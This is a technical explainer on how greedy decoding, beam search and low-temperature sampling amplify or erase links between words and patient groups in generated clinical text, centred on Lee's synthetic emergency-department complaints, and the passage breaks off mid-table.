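# How high-probability decoding exaggerates links between words and patient groups in generated clinical text

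## Background: from a patient record to generated text

Hospitals, researchers and software firms use language models to write clinical text, including visit notes, summaries and sets of synthetic records that stand in for real ones. For each patient, a language model assigns probabilities to many possible wordings, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses those probabilities to produce a text. Several popular decoding rules favour the most likely wording for each patient. Over a large set of texts, this distorts the word counts. A word somewhat more common in one group's real records can become far more common in that group's generated texts, or can vanish from both groups' texts.

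Take patients who come in feeling run down, some aged 65 or over and some younger. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the word that completes "Patient complains of ..." (the numbers are illustrative, and a real model would spread some probability over thousands of other words):

| Next word | Patient 65 or over | Patient under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| weakness | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| fatigue | 0.30 | 0.45 |
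| malaise | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If the model samples words in proportion to these probabilities, about 50 of every 100 older patients get a note with "weakness" in it, compared with 40 of every 100 younger ones. If it always picks the most likely word, every older patient gets "weakness" and every younger one gets "fatigue", so the rates for "weakness" become 100 and 0. "Malaise", which sampling would give to about 20 of every 100 older patients and 15 of every 100 younger ones, disappears from both groups. Only the decoding rule has changed, not the patients or the model. The first documented case of this effect involved synthetic emergency-department complaints.

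Here, a patient group is a set of patients who share a recorded characteristic such as age band, sex or race. A word-group association is the difference in how often a word appears in texts about one patient group and texts about another. Amplification means that this association is stronger in generated text than in a stated reference, such as the real records or text from the same model under a more neutral decoding rule.

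### How a model builds a text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), the vocabulary usually contains roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. A medical term may span several tokens, but for simplicity each word in the example counts as one.

The model starts from a prompt: the patient's record, or part of it, usually with some instructions. For every token in the vocabulary it computes a score, the logit z, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

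p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Each of these is a conditional probability, the probability that token i comes next given the prompt and the text so far. The decoding rule picks a token and adds it to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and this repeats until the rule picks a special end marker. The patient's group affects the probabilities through the prompt. Changing "age 78" to "age 34" in the record can shift every later set of probabilities a little, even if nothing else about the patient changes.

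By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

P(w_1, ..., w_m | record) = P(w_1 | record) × P(w_2 | record, w_1) × ... × P(w_m | record, w_1, ..., w_{m−1})

The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the texts of a large corpus as probable as possible. They therefore reflect how common a wording is. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". Training also pushes the model to match the proportions in the corpus. If 40 percent of comparable notes contain "weakness", a well-fitted model should give the word a probability near 0.4. A decoding rule that writes the word in all of the notes, or in none, discards the proportion that the model learned correctly.

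### Decoding rules

Aboulalaâ divides the choice of a word into two operations, transforming the probabilities and drawing from the result. Plain sampling skips the transformation and draws each next token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Over many texts, each wording therefore appears about as often as the model's probabilities imply, which makes plain sampling the natural baseline for judging any other decoding rule.

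Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. This does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose that, for an older patient, the next token is "weakness" with probability 0.5 or "fatigue" with probability 0.3. After "weakness", the most probable continuation is "for", but its probability is only 0.4 because the rest is spread over several other continuations. The product is 0.20. After "fatigue", "for" has probability 0.9, and the product is 0.27. Greedy decoding picks "weakness" and misses the more probable phrase. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, extending each one, and retaining those with the highest products. With a beam of two, it keeps both "weakness" and "fatigue" and ends up with "fatigue for". Over a long text, it can still miss the most probable wording because it drops most candidates.

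Top-k and top-p sampling remove the least likely tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then draw a token. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. For the older patient, setting k = 2 removes "malaise" and raises the probability of "weakness" from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. A threshold of 0.9 keeps all three words, 0.8 removes "malaise", and 0.5 leaves only "weakness", so top-p sampling then chooses the same word as greedy decoding.

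Temperature, written T, cuts nothing off and instead changes how unequal the probabilities are:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Software usually divides the logits by T before applying softmax. This gives the same result because logits are logarithms of probabilities plus a shared constant, which cancels. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher temperatures flatten it, and lower temperatures sharpen it. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the older patient's probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the middle column below.

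| Next word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weakness | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1 |
| fatigue | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |
| malaise | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so by convention that setting means greedy decoding. Sampling also approaches greedy decoding as T shrinks toward 0, because the ratio between any two probabilities is raised to the power 1/T. "Weakness" is 1.67 times as probable as "fatigue" at T = 1, 2.8 times at T = 0.5, and about 165 times at T = 0.1. The same exponent determines how temperature changes an odds ratio between patient groups.

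The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. Mode-seeking decoding is any rule that favours likely wordings more than plain sampling does. Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperature are all mode-seeking, and so is truncation, though more mildly. Users can combine these rules, for example by setting temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) also covers other decoding rules, including min-p sampling and repetition penalties.

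### Three measures of association

Suppose plain sampling produces one note for each of 100 older and 100 younger patients, and the counts come out exactly as the probabilities predict:

| Patient group | Notes with "weakness" | Notes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 50 | 50 |
| Under 65 | 40 | 60 |

The risk difference is one share minus the other, 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. The risk ratio is one share divided by the other, 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. (The term "risk" comes from epidemiology, where the outcome is usually a disease.) The odds are the number of notes with the word divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, (50/50)/(40/60) = 1.5. If there were no association, the risk difference would be 0 and both ratios would be 1.

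The word "malaise" appears in 20 of the older patients' notes and 15 of the younger patients', which gives a risk difference of 0.05, a risk ratio of 1.33 and an odds ratio of 1.42. "Malaise" therefore has a stronger link to older age than "weakness" by the risk ratio, but a weaker one by the risk difference and the odds ratio. The rankings differ because each measure accounts differently for how common a word is. A difference of five percentage points is a large relative change for a rare word and a small one for a common word. The risk ratio also has a ceiling. If 40 percent of the younger patients' notes contain a word, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, because the older patients' share cannot exceed 1. The risk ratio also depends on whether one counts the notes that contain a word or the notes that lack it. Older patients' notes contain "weakness" 1.25 times as often as younger patients' notes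 do, but younger patients' notes lack it 1.2 times as often as older patients' notes do. The odds ratio is 1.5 either way. For rare words, the risk ratio and odds ratio are nearly equal (2 percent against 1 percent gives 2.00 and 2.02).

Greedy decoding gives the extreme case. If "weakness" appears in 100% of the texts for one group and 0% for the other, the risk difference reaches its maximum of 1, and both ratios require division by zero. If "malaise" appears in 0% of the texts for both groups, the risk difference is 0, which can look like an absence of bias, and both ratios are undefined. Anyone claiming that a decoding rule amplified an association therefore needs to name the measure.

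### What people generate, and why at low temperature

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*, reviewed 113 studies from 2018 to 2024, with the yearly number rising from 2 to 40. They sort the applications into synthetic clinical text, automated documentation, summaries, radiology reports and dialogue systems. Synthetic records exist largely because privacy rules make real notes hard to share, while artificial ones can be given to outside researchers or used to train other software. Documentation tools draft the visit note, and summarizers condense a long record. Models also write teaching vignettes, which are short invented cases for students, and rephrase existing notes to remove identifying details or make them readable for the patient.

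The decoding rule probably affects wording much more in some of these uses than in others. A summary's source text, which includes the clinician's own words, constrains its wording, but a model that writes a synthetic complaint from an age, a sex and a diagnosis code has almost no wording to follow. Synthetic records are also the texts whose word counts people are most likely to analyse.

People choose low temperature for such work mainly because they reasonably want repeatability and fewer odd outputs. An auditor who runs the same record twice would like to get the same note. Suppose also that each step carries a 1 percent chance of a token that does not belong. Under plain sampling, a 100-token note then has only a 37 percent chance of containing no such token (0.99 to the power 100), and a lower temperature shrinks that 1 percent. In early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,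 also recommended temperatures near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and near 1 for creative and generative ones. A clinical note could fit either category, and anyone who considers it factual work will choose a low temperature.

Low temperature does not make output fully repeatable. Anthropic warned at the time that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0, and according to Google's *Content generation parameters*, even a fixed random seed does not guarantee identical output. A more basic problem is that low temperature reduces variation between notes. Getting the same note twice for one patient is useful, but a synthetic dataset needs notes for many similar patients that vary the way real notes do.

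The usual quality checks are unlikely to reveal exaggerated links between words and patient groups. Of the 113 studies that Lyu and colleagues reviewed, 74 used ROUGE and 60 used BLEU. Both scores measure how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text, and neither compares word frequencies between patient groups.

### Which models still accept a temperature setting

As of December 2026, many of the newest commercial models no longer let users set temperature and top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers cannot use the settings with them. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

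According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, including Opus 5, return an error for any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that trigger an error on that model. Anthropic also blocks some values on its top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default temperatures in November, according to an entry in Anthropic's *Release notes*.

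Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026, and advises deleting all three settings when moving to Gemini 4. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them, so a researcher who requests a temperature of 0 gets neither greedy decoding nor an error message, and may unknowingly report a setting that had no effect.

Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* explains that Gemini 3's reasoning abilities work best at the default settings. Google adds that the model "manages its own sampling", so outsiders cannot tell how close the output is to plain sampling, or rerun the same records at another temperature to compare. Google advises users who want determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction. An instruction that fixes the wording would also make notes more uniform, but by changing the probabilities of words rather than the rule for selecting words from those probabilities.

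None of this affects open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone who runs such a model can access its token probabilities and apply any decoding rule to them. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* documents that Ollama, a program for running these models locally, still accepts sampling settings. A hospital that keeps its records in-house and generates text locally can therefore still set the temperature to 0.

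## The first documented case: synthetic emergency-department complaints

The chief complaint is the short note that someone types when a patient arrives at an emergency department, giving the reason for the visit, such as "shortness of breath". In *Natural language generation for electronic health records* (2018), Lee, who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, trained a neural network to write chief complaints from the coded part of a visit record. Lee wanted hospitals to be able to share realistic records without exposing patients. Programs at the time could generate the coded fields but not the text.

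Health departments use chief complaints for syndromic surveillance. *Chief complaint classification with recurrent neural networks*, by Lee, Levin and colleagues, describes this as detecting and monitoring health indicators through sources such as emergency records. Surveillance often involves comparing how often a word appears in different groups of patients. Lee therefore checked whether a few words had the same distribution in the synthetic and real text, and found that the link between "fall" and old age was roughly twice as strong in the synthetic text.

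### How Lee generated the text

New York City's health department supplied about 5.5 million visit records from January 2016 to August 2017. Lee dropped every record with a word that occurred fewer than ten times, and every complaint longer than 18 words. This left about 4.8 million record-text pairs and a vocabulary of 23,091 words. Lee trained the network on three quarters of the pairs and kept 50,000 of the rest for the final tests. Because the filtering removed some rare words before training, their absence from the generated text is not due to the network or the decoding rule.

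Each record became a string of 403 zeros and ones representing age group, gender, diagnosis codes, hospital, mode of arrival, how the visit ended, month and year. About 15 percent of the records had no diagnosis. The network was an encoder-decoder model, a design common in machine translation. Its encoder compressed the record into a shorter list of numbers. Its decoder, a long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network, then computed the probability of each possible next word. The decoder is part of the network and is separate from the decoding rule.

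Lee applied six decoding rules to the same trained network: greedy decoding, beam search with 3, 5 or 10 partial sentences, sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and plain sampling.

In one published example, a woman in her early fifties with a diagnosis of hypertension had come in with "generalized chest pain and blurred vision", and greedy decoding produced "elevated bp". In another, a woman in her early twenties with asthma had the real complaint "shortness of breath on and off x 3 week", and greedy decoding gave "shortness of breath". Greedy decoding produced 3,597 different sentences on the test set, or about one for every 14 records if Lee ran it on all 50,000. Of those sentences, 1,144 appeared nowhere in the source data, so the network did more than copy. Lee does not say how many different sentences the real test complaints contained, so it is unclear how much variety was lost.

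### The counts for "fall"

Lee compared patients over 80 with patients aged 20 to 24. The counts are his, and the other figures follow from them.

| Text | Over 80 (2,234 patients) | Aged 20 to 24 (4,009 patients) | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 207 (9.3%) | 48 (1.2%) | 8.1 points | 7.7 | 8.4 (6.1 to 11.6) |
| Synthetic | 229 (10.3%) | 27 (0.7%) | 9.6 points | 15.2 | 16.8 (11.3 to 25.2) |

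Lee introduces this as a comparison of odds ratios and reports that "fall" was nearly 8 times as likely to appear for the older patients in the authentic text and about 15 times as likely in the synthetic text. Those figures are risk ratios: (207/2,234)/(48/4,009) = 7.7 for the authentic text and (229/2,234)/(27/4,009) = 15.2 for the synthetic text. The odds ratios are (207/2,027)/(48/3,961) = 8.4 and (229/2,005)/(27/3,982) = 16.8. The mislabeling makes little difference here because the word is fairly rare in both groups, and the association about doubled by either measure.

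The risk ratio doubled mostly because "fall" appeared less often among the younger patients. It appeared for 21 fewer of them, a decrease of 44 percent, and for 22 more of the older patients, an increase of 11 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the drop among the younger patients accounts for about 85 percent of the rise in the risk ratio. The risk difference grew much less, by 1.5 percentage points. The total for the two groups went from 255 complaints to 256, so someone who checked only the overall frequency of "fall" in these patients would have missed the change.

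Lee gives no margins of error. The intervals in the table use a standard approximation from the CBU statistics Wiki's *Testing an odds ratio*, in which the variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. For the authentic text, the variance is 1/207 + 1/2,027 + 1/48 + 1/3,961 = 0.026, and its square root is 0.163. Dividing and multiplying the odds ratio by exp(1.96 × 0.163) = 1.38 gives the lower and upper ends of the interval. The synthetic interval is wider mainly because only 27 younger patients had the word.

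The odds ratios may differ even though their intervals overlap slightly. The usual method for comparing two such ratios, described in *Epidemiology of Rounding Error*, would put the increase at 2.0 times, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.3. But that method assumes independent samples, and Lee's two texts describe the same 6,243 patients. Someone who really fell is probably more likely than others to have the word in both texts, and this correlation would make the interval too wide. A proper test would require knowing which patients gained the word and which lost it, but Lee reports only totals. The increase is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

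A more charitable reading is that the network, which had the diagnosis codes as input, may have been writing "fall" for patients who had fallen but whose real complaint mentioned only, say, a sore hip. The odds ratio for a diagnosis of a fall was 12.71, which is between the authentic and synthetic figures for the word and within the synthetic interval. The word would have had that same odds ratio if it had appeared for exactly the patients with the diagnosis. Lee's counts cannot rule out this explanation. Even so, the synthetic text would misrepresent what staff type when patients arrive, which is what surveillance analysts work with.

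Lee does not state which decoding rule produced the "fall" counts. It was probably greedy decoding, because that rule had the best scores and Lee used it for a later check on names. Lee also did not calculate the odds ratio under each of the six rules. A count from plain samples would have shown how much of the doubling was already present in the network's probabilities.

### Words that faded or disappeared

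The abbreviation "preg" appeared in the authentic complaints of 134 women and no men, and in the synthetic complaints of 44 women and no men. Lee took the absence of men as a rough sign that the network can learn to avoid highly improbable pairings. The odds ratio is undefined in both sets, but by the risk difference, the association between "preg" and women became weaker, while the one for "fall" became stronger.

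The synthetic text may not have mentioned fewer pregnancies. Staff can also write "pregnant" or give the number of weeks, and the network may have used one of those wordings more often. Lee reports no counts for those alternatives.

In both texts, "overdose" appeared for 10 patients aged 20 to 24 and for none aged 5 to 9. With counts this small, a moderate distortion could easily go unnoticed. Lee gives counts by age or sex only for these three words. He writes that the increase is not unique to falls, but gives no figures for another word.

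Names disappeared completely. Patients' names were not in the data, but some complaints mentioned a referring physician or another person involved in the admission. To find these names, Lee trained word vectors, which place words used in similar contexts close together, and searched the neighbourhood of known names until no new ones turned up. The search found 84. They appeared in 224 authentic complaints and in none of the greedy complaints for the same records. (Lee puts the number of records at 1.6 million, although his own split leaves only 1.2 million outside the training set.)

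Lee had predicted this result. A name that appears in a tiny fraction of complaints will almost never be the most probable next word. This helps privacy, though a list of 84 names is not exhaustive and chief complaints contain few names anyway. The same effect is bad for surveillance, because epidemiologists detect outbreaks by looking for new words in complaints, and new words are also rare at first.

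### Scores for the six decoding rules

Lee first measured how closely each synthetic complaint resembled the real complaint for the same visit. Positive predictive value (PPV) is roughly the share of the synthetic wording that also occurs in the real complaint, and sensitivity is the share of the real wording that also occurs in the synthetic one. F1 combines the two. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and embedding similarity gives credit for related words, such as "od" and "overdose".

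| Decoding rule | PPV | Sensitivity | F1 | CIDEr | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.361 | 0.242 | 0.267 | 0.246 | 0.669 |
| Beam search, 3 sentences | 0.332 | 0.179 | 0.212 | 0.201 | 0.621 |
| Beam search, 5 sentences | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.598 |
| Beam search, 10 sentences | 0.319 | 0.141 | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.573 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.221 | 0.239 | 0.219 | 0.654 |
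| Plain sampling, T = 1 | 0.181 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.597 |

Greedy decoding scored best on all five measures. Lee writes that plain sampling scored worst, but this is true for only three of them. The widest beam search scored lower than sampling on sensitivity and embedding similarity.

Scores like these favour likely wordings even when the network's probabilities are perfect. In the earlier example, the older patient's probabilities were 0.5 for "weakness", 0.3 for "fatigue" and 0.2 for "malaise". If real notes follow the same proportions, always writing "weakness" matches the real word 50 percent of the time. Plain sampling reproduces those proportions but matches the real word only 38 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A researcher who picks a decoding rule by its overlap score will therefore tend to pick one that distorts the word counts.

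Lee also tested whether a program could recover the diagnosis from the complaint. He trained a classifier on authentic complaints, then ran it on authentic and synthetic complaints from the test set. The scores are weighted averages over the diagnosis codes, so F1 can be lower than both measures it combines.

| Text | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.419 |
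| Greedy | 0.520 | 0.584 | 0.471 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.543 | 0.448 |
| Beam search, 3 sentences | 0.489 | 0.562 | 0.444 |
| Beam search, 5 sentences | 0.469 | 0.545 | 0.428 |
| Beam search, 10 sentences | 0.435 | 0.532 | 0.400 |
| Plain sampling, T = 1 | 0.386 | 0.405 | 0.355 |

The classifier did better on greedy text than on the real complaints it had learned from. Lee suggests that the network removes noise, which makes the clinical information easier to extract. This is partly right, but the network was also given the diagnosis code, and for the woman with hypertension it more or less restated that code. "Elevated bp" is a much easier clue to hypertension than chest pain and blurred vision. When generated complaints point to the diagnosis more clearly than real ones do, the link between words and diagnoses has become stronger, and Lee acknowledges that the model "in some cases,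 amplifies" these relationships.

This table is also the study's best evidence about the effect of the decoding rule. The same network produced all six synthetic sets, so the gap of almost 12 points in F1 between greedy decoding and plain sampling comes from the choice of rule. This comparison concerns diagnoses, however, and the study has no equivalent for age or sex.

A wider beam generally finds more probable sentences, yet the classifier's scores fell as the beam widened. One likely reason is that wider beams produced shorter complaints, which can be more probable but less informative. Lee's beam samples include some as short as "etoh" (alcohol) and "mvc" (a motor vehicle collision), and in the first table sensitivity fell much more than PPV, as one would expect if the complaints were getting shorter.

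### Lee's explanation and warning

Lee attributes the distortion to training. He argues that the network learns to make the real sentences as probable as possible given their records, so the decoding rules tend to choose common words and the text settles on the "most canonical descriptions" of the coded variables. This explanation conflates training with decoding. Training favours the real proportions, and greedy decoding and the other mode-seeking rules then add a preference for common words.

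In his June 2018 preprint, Lee wrote only that the model amplifies associations. In the version published that November, he added that it amplifies the more common ones "while attenuating less commonly observed associations". He also changed his claim about how much epidemiological information survives, from much of it to "some but not all". The added distinction between common and less common associations fits the "preg" counts, but Lee did not connect the two, and he reported no test that sorts associations by how common they are.

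Lee warned that if a hospital gives outside researchers synthetic records to explore before they get access to the real ones, the researchers could choose their hypotheses based on distorted associations. He expected less trouble when people use the records to develop software.

Later readers have sometimes missed this warning. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 articles, and its summary table lists an odds ratio among the evaluation methods only for Lee's. The review describes Lee's result as a satisfactory resemblance between the real and synthetic text, citing the "preg" counts in support but leaving out "fall".

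The same review found that researchers have largely moved from networks like Lee's to GPT-type models, but some still start from the same sort of input. *Almost Clinical* (2026) describes synthetic mental health records that a large language model generated from templates filled in with demographic details, clinical characteristics and treatment history. The records' designers varied those details partly to look for bias in how the model reasons about different patients.

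## Why high-probability decoding settles on canonical descriptions

The canonical description of a patient is the wording to which the model gives the highest probability, given that patient's record. If r is the record and w stands for any possible text,

c(r) = argmax_w P(w | r)

where "argmax" means the w with the largest probability. Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperature all push text toward c(r), although none of them is certain to produce it.

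A canonical description can be wrong about the patient because it depends only on the record. Two patients with identical records share one canonical description, even if one tripped on a rug and the other passed out. A canonical description can also differ from the most common wording in the corpus. In the earlier example, "weakness" is canonical for older patients and "fatigue" for younger ones. If only one patient in ten is 65 or over, "fatigue" is the most common word overall (43.5 percent of notes, against 41 percent for "weakness"), but greedy decoding still produces "weakness" for every older patient. Because each group can have its own canonical wording, mode-seeking decoding can exaggerate differences in wording between groups as well as make all the text blander.

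The canonical description also depends on the model. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models to write out probabilities for choices such as which airport a traveller would fly to. Each model's top choices settled quickly when the question was repeated, but different models rarely agreed. Even between Llama models of different sizes, agreement on the top five airports stayed below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is only indirect evidence about wording, because the probabilities a model writes out may differ from the ones it uses to pick tokens.

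### The most probable outcome is rarely typical

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. Yet Yoshida (2023) points out in *Making the Most of your Model* that about 97 percent of 100-flip sequences contain between 50 and 70 heads. The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times (1.5 to the power 40) as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences with 60 heads.

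*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines the information content of a text as −log P(w), and the entropy as the average information content of texts drawn from the model. In information theory, a text is typical if its information content is close to the entropy. For the coin, the entropy is 97.1 bits. A sequence with 60 heads has the same information content, while the all-heads sequence has only 73.7 bits.

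Yoshida gives a similar example with four-word sentences. Each position has one common word with a probability of 10 percent and 90 rare words with a probability of 1 percent each. The most probable sentence consists of the four common words, but it accounts for only one sentence in 10,000. About 66 percent of sentences contain no common word.

The most probable text is sometimes better than a typical one. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A typical story has about ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none (0.9 to the power 100), but the single most probable story has no errors. A canonical description may likewise suit a teaching vignette, where standard wording helps the student, but a dataset for counting words needs the typical mixture.

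*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) turned typicality into a decoding rule that keeps only tokens whose information content is close to the entropy at that step, which can exclude the most probable token. For the older patient in the earlier example, the entropy is 1.03 in natural-log units, and the information content is 0.69 for "weakness", 1.20 for "fatigue" and 1.61 for "malaise". A cutoff of 0.2 on either side keeps only "fatigue". For the younger patient, the same cutoff keeps only "weakness". The rule would then give each patient the word that greedy decoding gives the other, so avoiding the mode does not by itself preserve word counts.

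### Training to predict text does not cause the effect

The arithmetic of training suggests that training does not cause canonical wording, although Lee and others have blamed it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), for example, wrote in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that standard per-word training leaves models "forced to favor the lowest common denominator".

Training minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 50 percent of comparable notes say "weakness", 30 percent "fatigue" and 20 percent "malaise". A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03, while one that gives "weakness" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each has a loss of 2.31. More generally, Aboulalaâ states that the logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities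 achieve the best expected score.

Plain sampling draws each word with the probability the model assigns it, so a perfectly fitted model would reproduce the word frequencies in its training data for every patient group, apart from chance variation. Real models fit imperfectly, and plain sampling reproduces their errors, but the training objective doesn't reward a model for exaggerating how often a common word appears.

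Holtzman and colleagues' results also point to decoding. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and compared several decoding rules. Perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely options per token, so low perplexity means highly probable text. Self-BLEU measures how much the passages resemble one another.

| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Passages stuck in a loop |
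|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
| Sampling, T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |

All the machine text came from one model, but it was repetitive only under some decoding rules. Plain sampling came closest to human word frequencies, although it slightly overused rare words. Its text had almost twice the perplexity of human text and often became incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to an unreliable tail, tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high. This fault in the model leads to too many rare words.

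Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued more directly that training was not to blame. (MAP decoding means seeking the most probable text.) They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. For sentences not used in training, they compared human translations with plain samples and beam search output from these models. The samples mostly resembled the human translations in length, word choice and word order. Beam search output was usually shorter, and on nearly every measure of wording it resembled the training data least.

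People also use "mode-seeking" for a type of training objective, as distinct from a decoding method. If P is the distribution of the data and Q that of the model, ordinary training minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)). This becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a wording that occurs in the data, so the model has to cover all the wordings. The reverse KL divergence, Σ Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w)), heavily penalizes text that hardly ever occurs in the data but barely penalizes leaving out real wordings. A model trained to minimize it that cannot match the data fully will tend to concentrate on a few common wordings. This narrowing is in the model's probabilities, as is any narrowing from post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), so it would appear even under plain sampling.

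### How rare wordings drop out

Greedy decoding drops even fairly common words, such as "fatigue" for the older patient. In beam search, an uncommon wording appears in the output only if it stays among the most probable partial texts at every step and then scores highest among the finished texts. A wider beam considers more wordings, but the same record still yields the same single text.

Low temperature removes rare wordings gradually. In Yoshida's four-word sentences, each rare word is a tenth as probable as the common word. At T = 0.5 that ratio falls to a hundredth, and at T = 0.2 to one in 100,000. Because there are 90 rare words at each position, their combined share falls more slowly at first:

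| Temperature | Common word | All 90 rare words | Sentences with no common word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost none |

A setting of 0.7, which many people would consider mild, already halves the share of sentences made up entirely of rare words.

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured this loss in translation models by varying the temperature between 0 and 1. At T = 1, word frequencies differed from those in human translations about as much as two batches of human translations differ from each other. The match was worse under beam search. Low temperature and beam search also shifted pronouns toward whichever gender was more common in the training data. This meant male pronouns in English translations and "sie" in German ones, since "sie"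 is frequent because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

In the most striking result from Roberts and colleagues, sampling recovered 35 percent of the occurrences of "she" when translating German into English, while beam search recovered only 4 percent. To give both systems the same overall translation score, they trained the beam search model for only a third of one pass through the data, so undertraining may explain some of the gap.

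Roberts and colleagues also tested label smoothing, a training adjustment that moves a little probability from the correct word to all the others. It made sampled text match human word frequencies less well, so changing the training objective can also distort proportions. But label smoothing spreads probability out, whereas canonical descriptions come from concentrating it.

### Competition between synonyms

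A wording can be canonical even when the idea it expresses is not the most probable one. Suppose a record leaves open why an older patient ended up on the floor, and the model gives these probabilities to the word after "Patient" (again, the numbers are illustrative):

| Next word | Probability | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| fainted | 0.40 | faint |
| fell | 0.28 | fall |
| slipped | 0.25 | fall |
| tripped | 0.07 | fall |

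The idea of a fall has a probability of 0.60, but greedy decoding writes "fainted". For 100 such patients, plain sampling would mention a fall in about 60 notes, and greedy decoding would never mention one. Sampling at T = 0.5 raises the probability of "fainted" from 40 to 52 percent, which already makes the less probable idea the more likely output.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in multiple-choice tests, where strings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single concept. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the split as the probability of all the words for a concept minus the probability of the one word on the answer list. For a fall represented by "fell", this is 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32. The split cannot change the winner if it is smaller than the gap between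 the top two answers. Here it is larger than the 0.12 gap between "fainted" and "fell", and it does change the winner.

The result depends on staff writing habits unrelated to the patients. If everyone at the hospital wrote "fell" for all three kinds of fall, the word would have a probability of 0.60, and greedy decoding would produce it for all 100 patients. Greedy decoding therefore favors events with one standard name over events with several. Adding up synonyms afterwards cannot recover the missing falls, because greedy decoding produced none of the three words.

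### The most probable next token and the most probable whole text

As in the earlier "fatigue for" example, greedy decoding can miss the most probable whole text, and this can change which idea a note expresses. Suppose the fall wordings all start with the same word: "had a fall" (0.28), "had a slip" (0.25) and "had a trip" (0.07). The alternative is "fainted" (0.40). The token "had" now has a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding picks it and continues to "had a fall", even though "fainted" is still the most probable whole text. The ideas and their probabilities are the same as before, but the shared opening word has changed greedy decoding's output from "fainted" to "had a fall".

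Temperature also works token by token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe it as a common misconception that low-temperature sampling amounts to raising the probability of each whole text to a power and rescaling. With an exponent of 2, which corresponds to T = 0.5, the two procedures move this example in opposite directions:

| Procedure | "fainted" | Some kind of fall |
|---|---|---|
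| Plain sampling | 40% | 60% |
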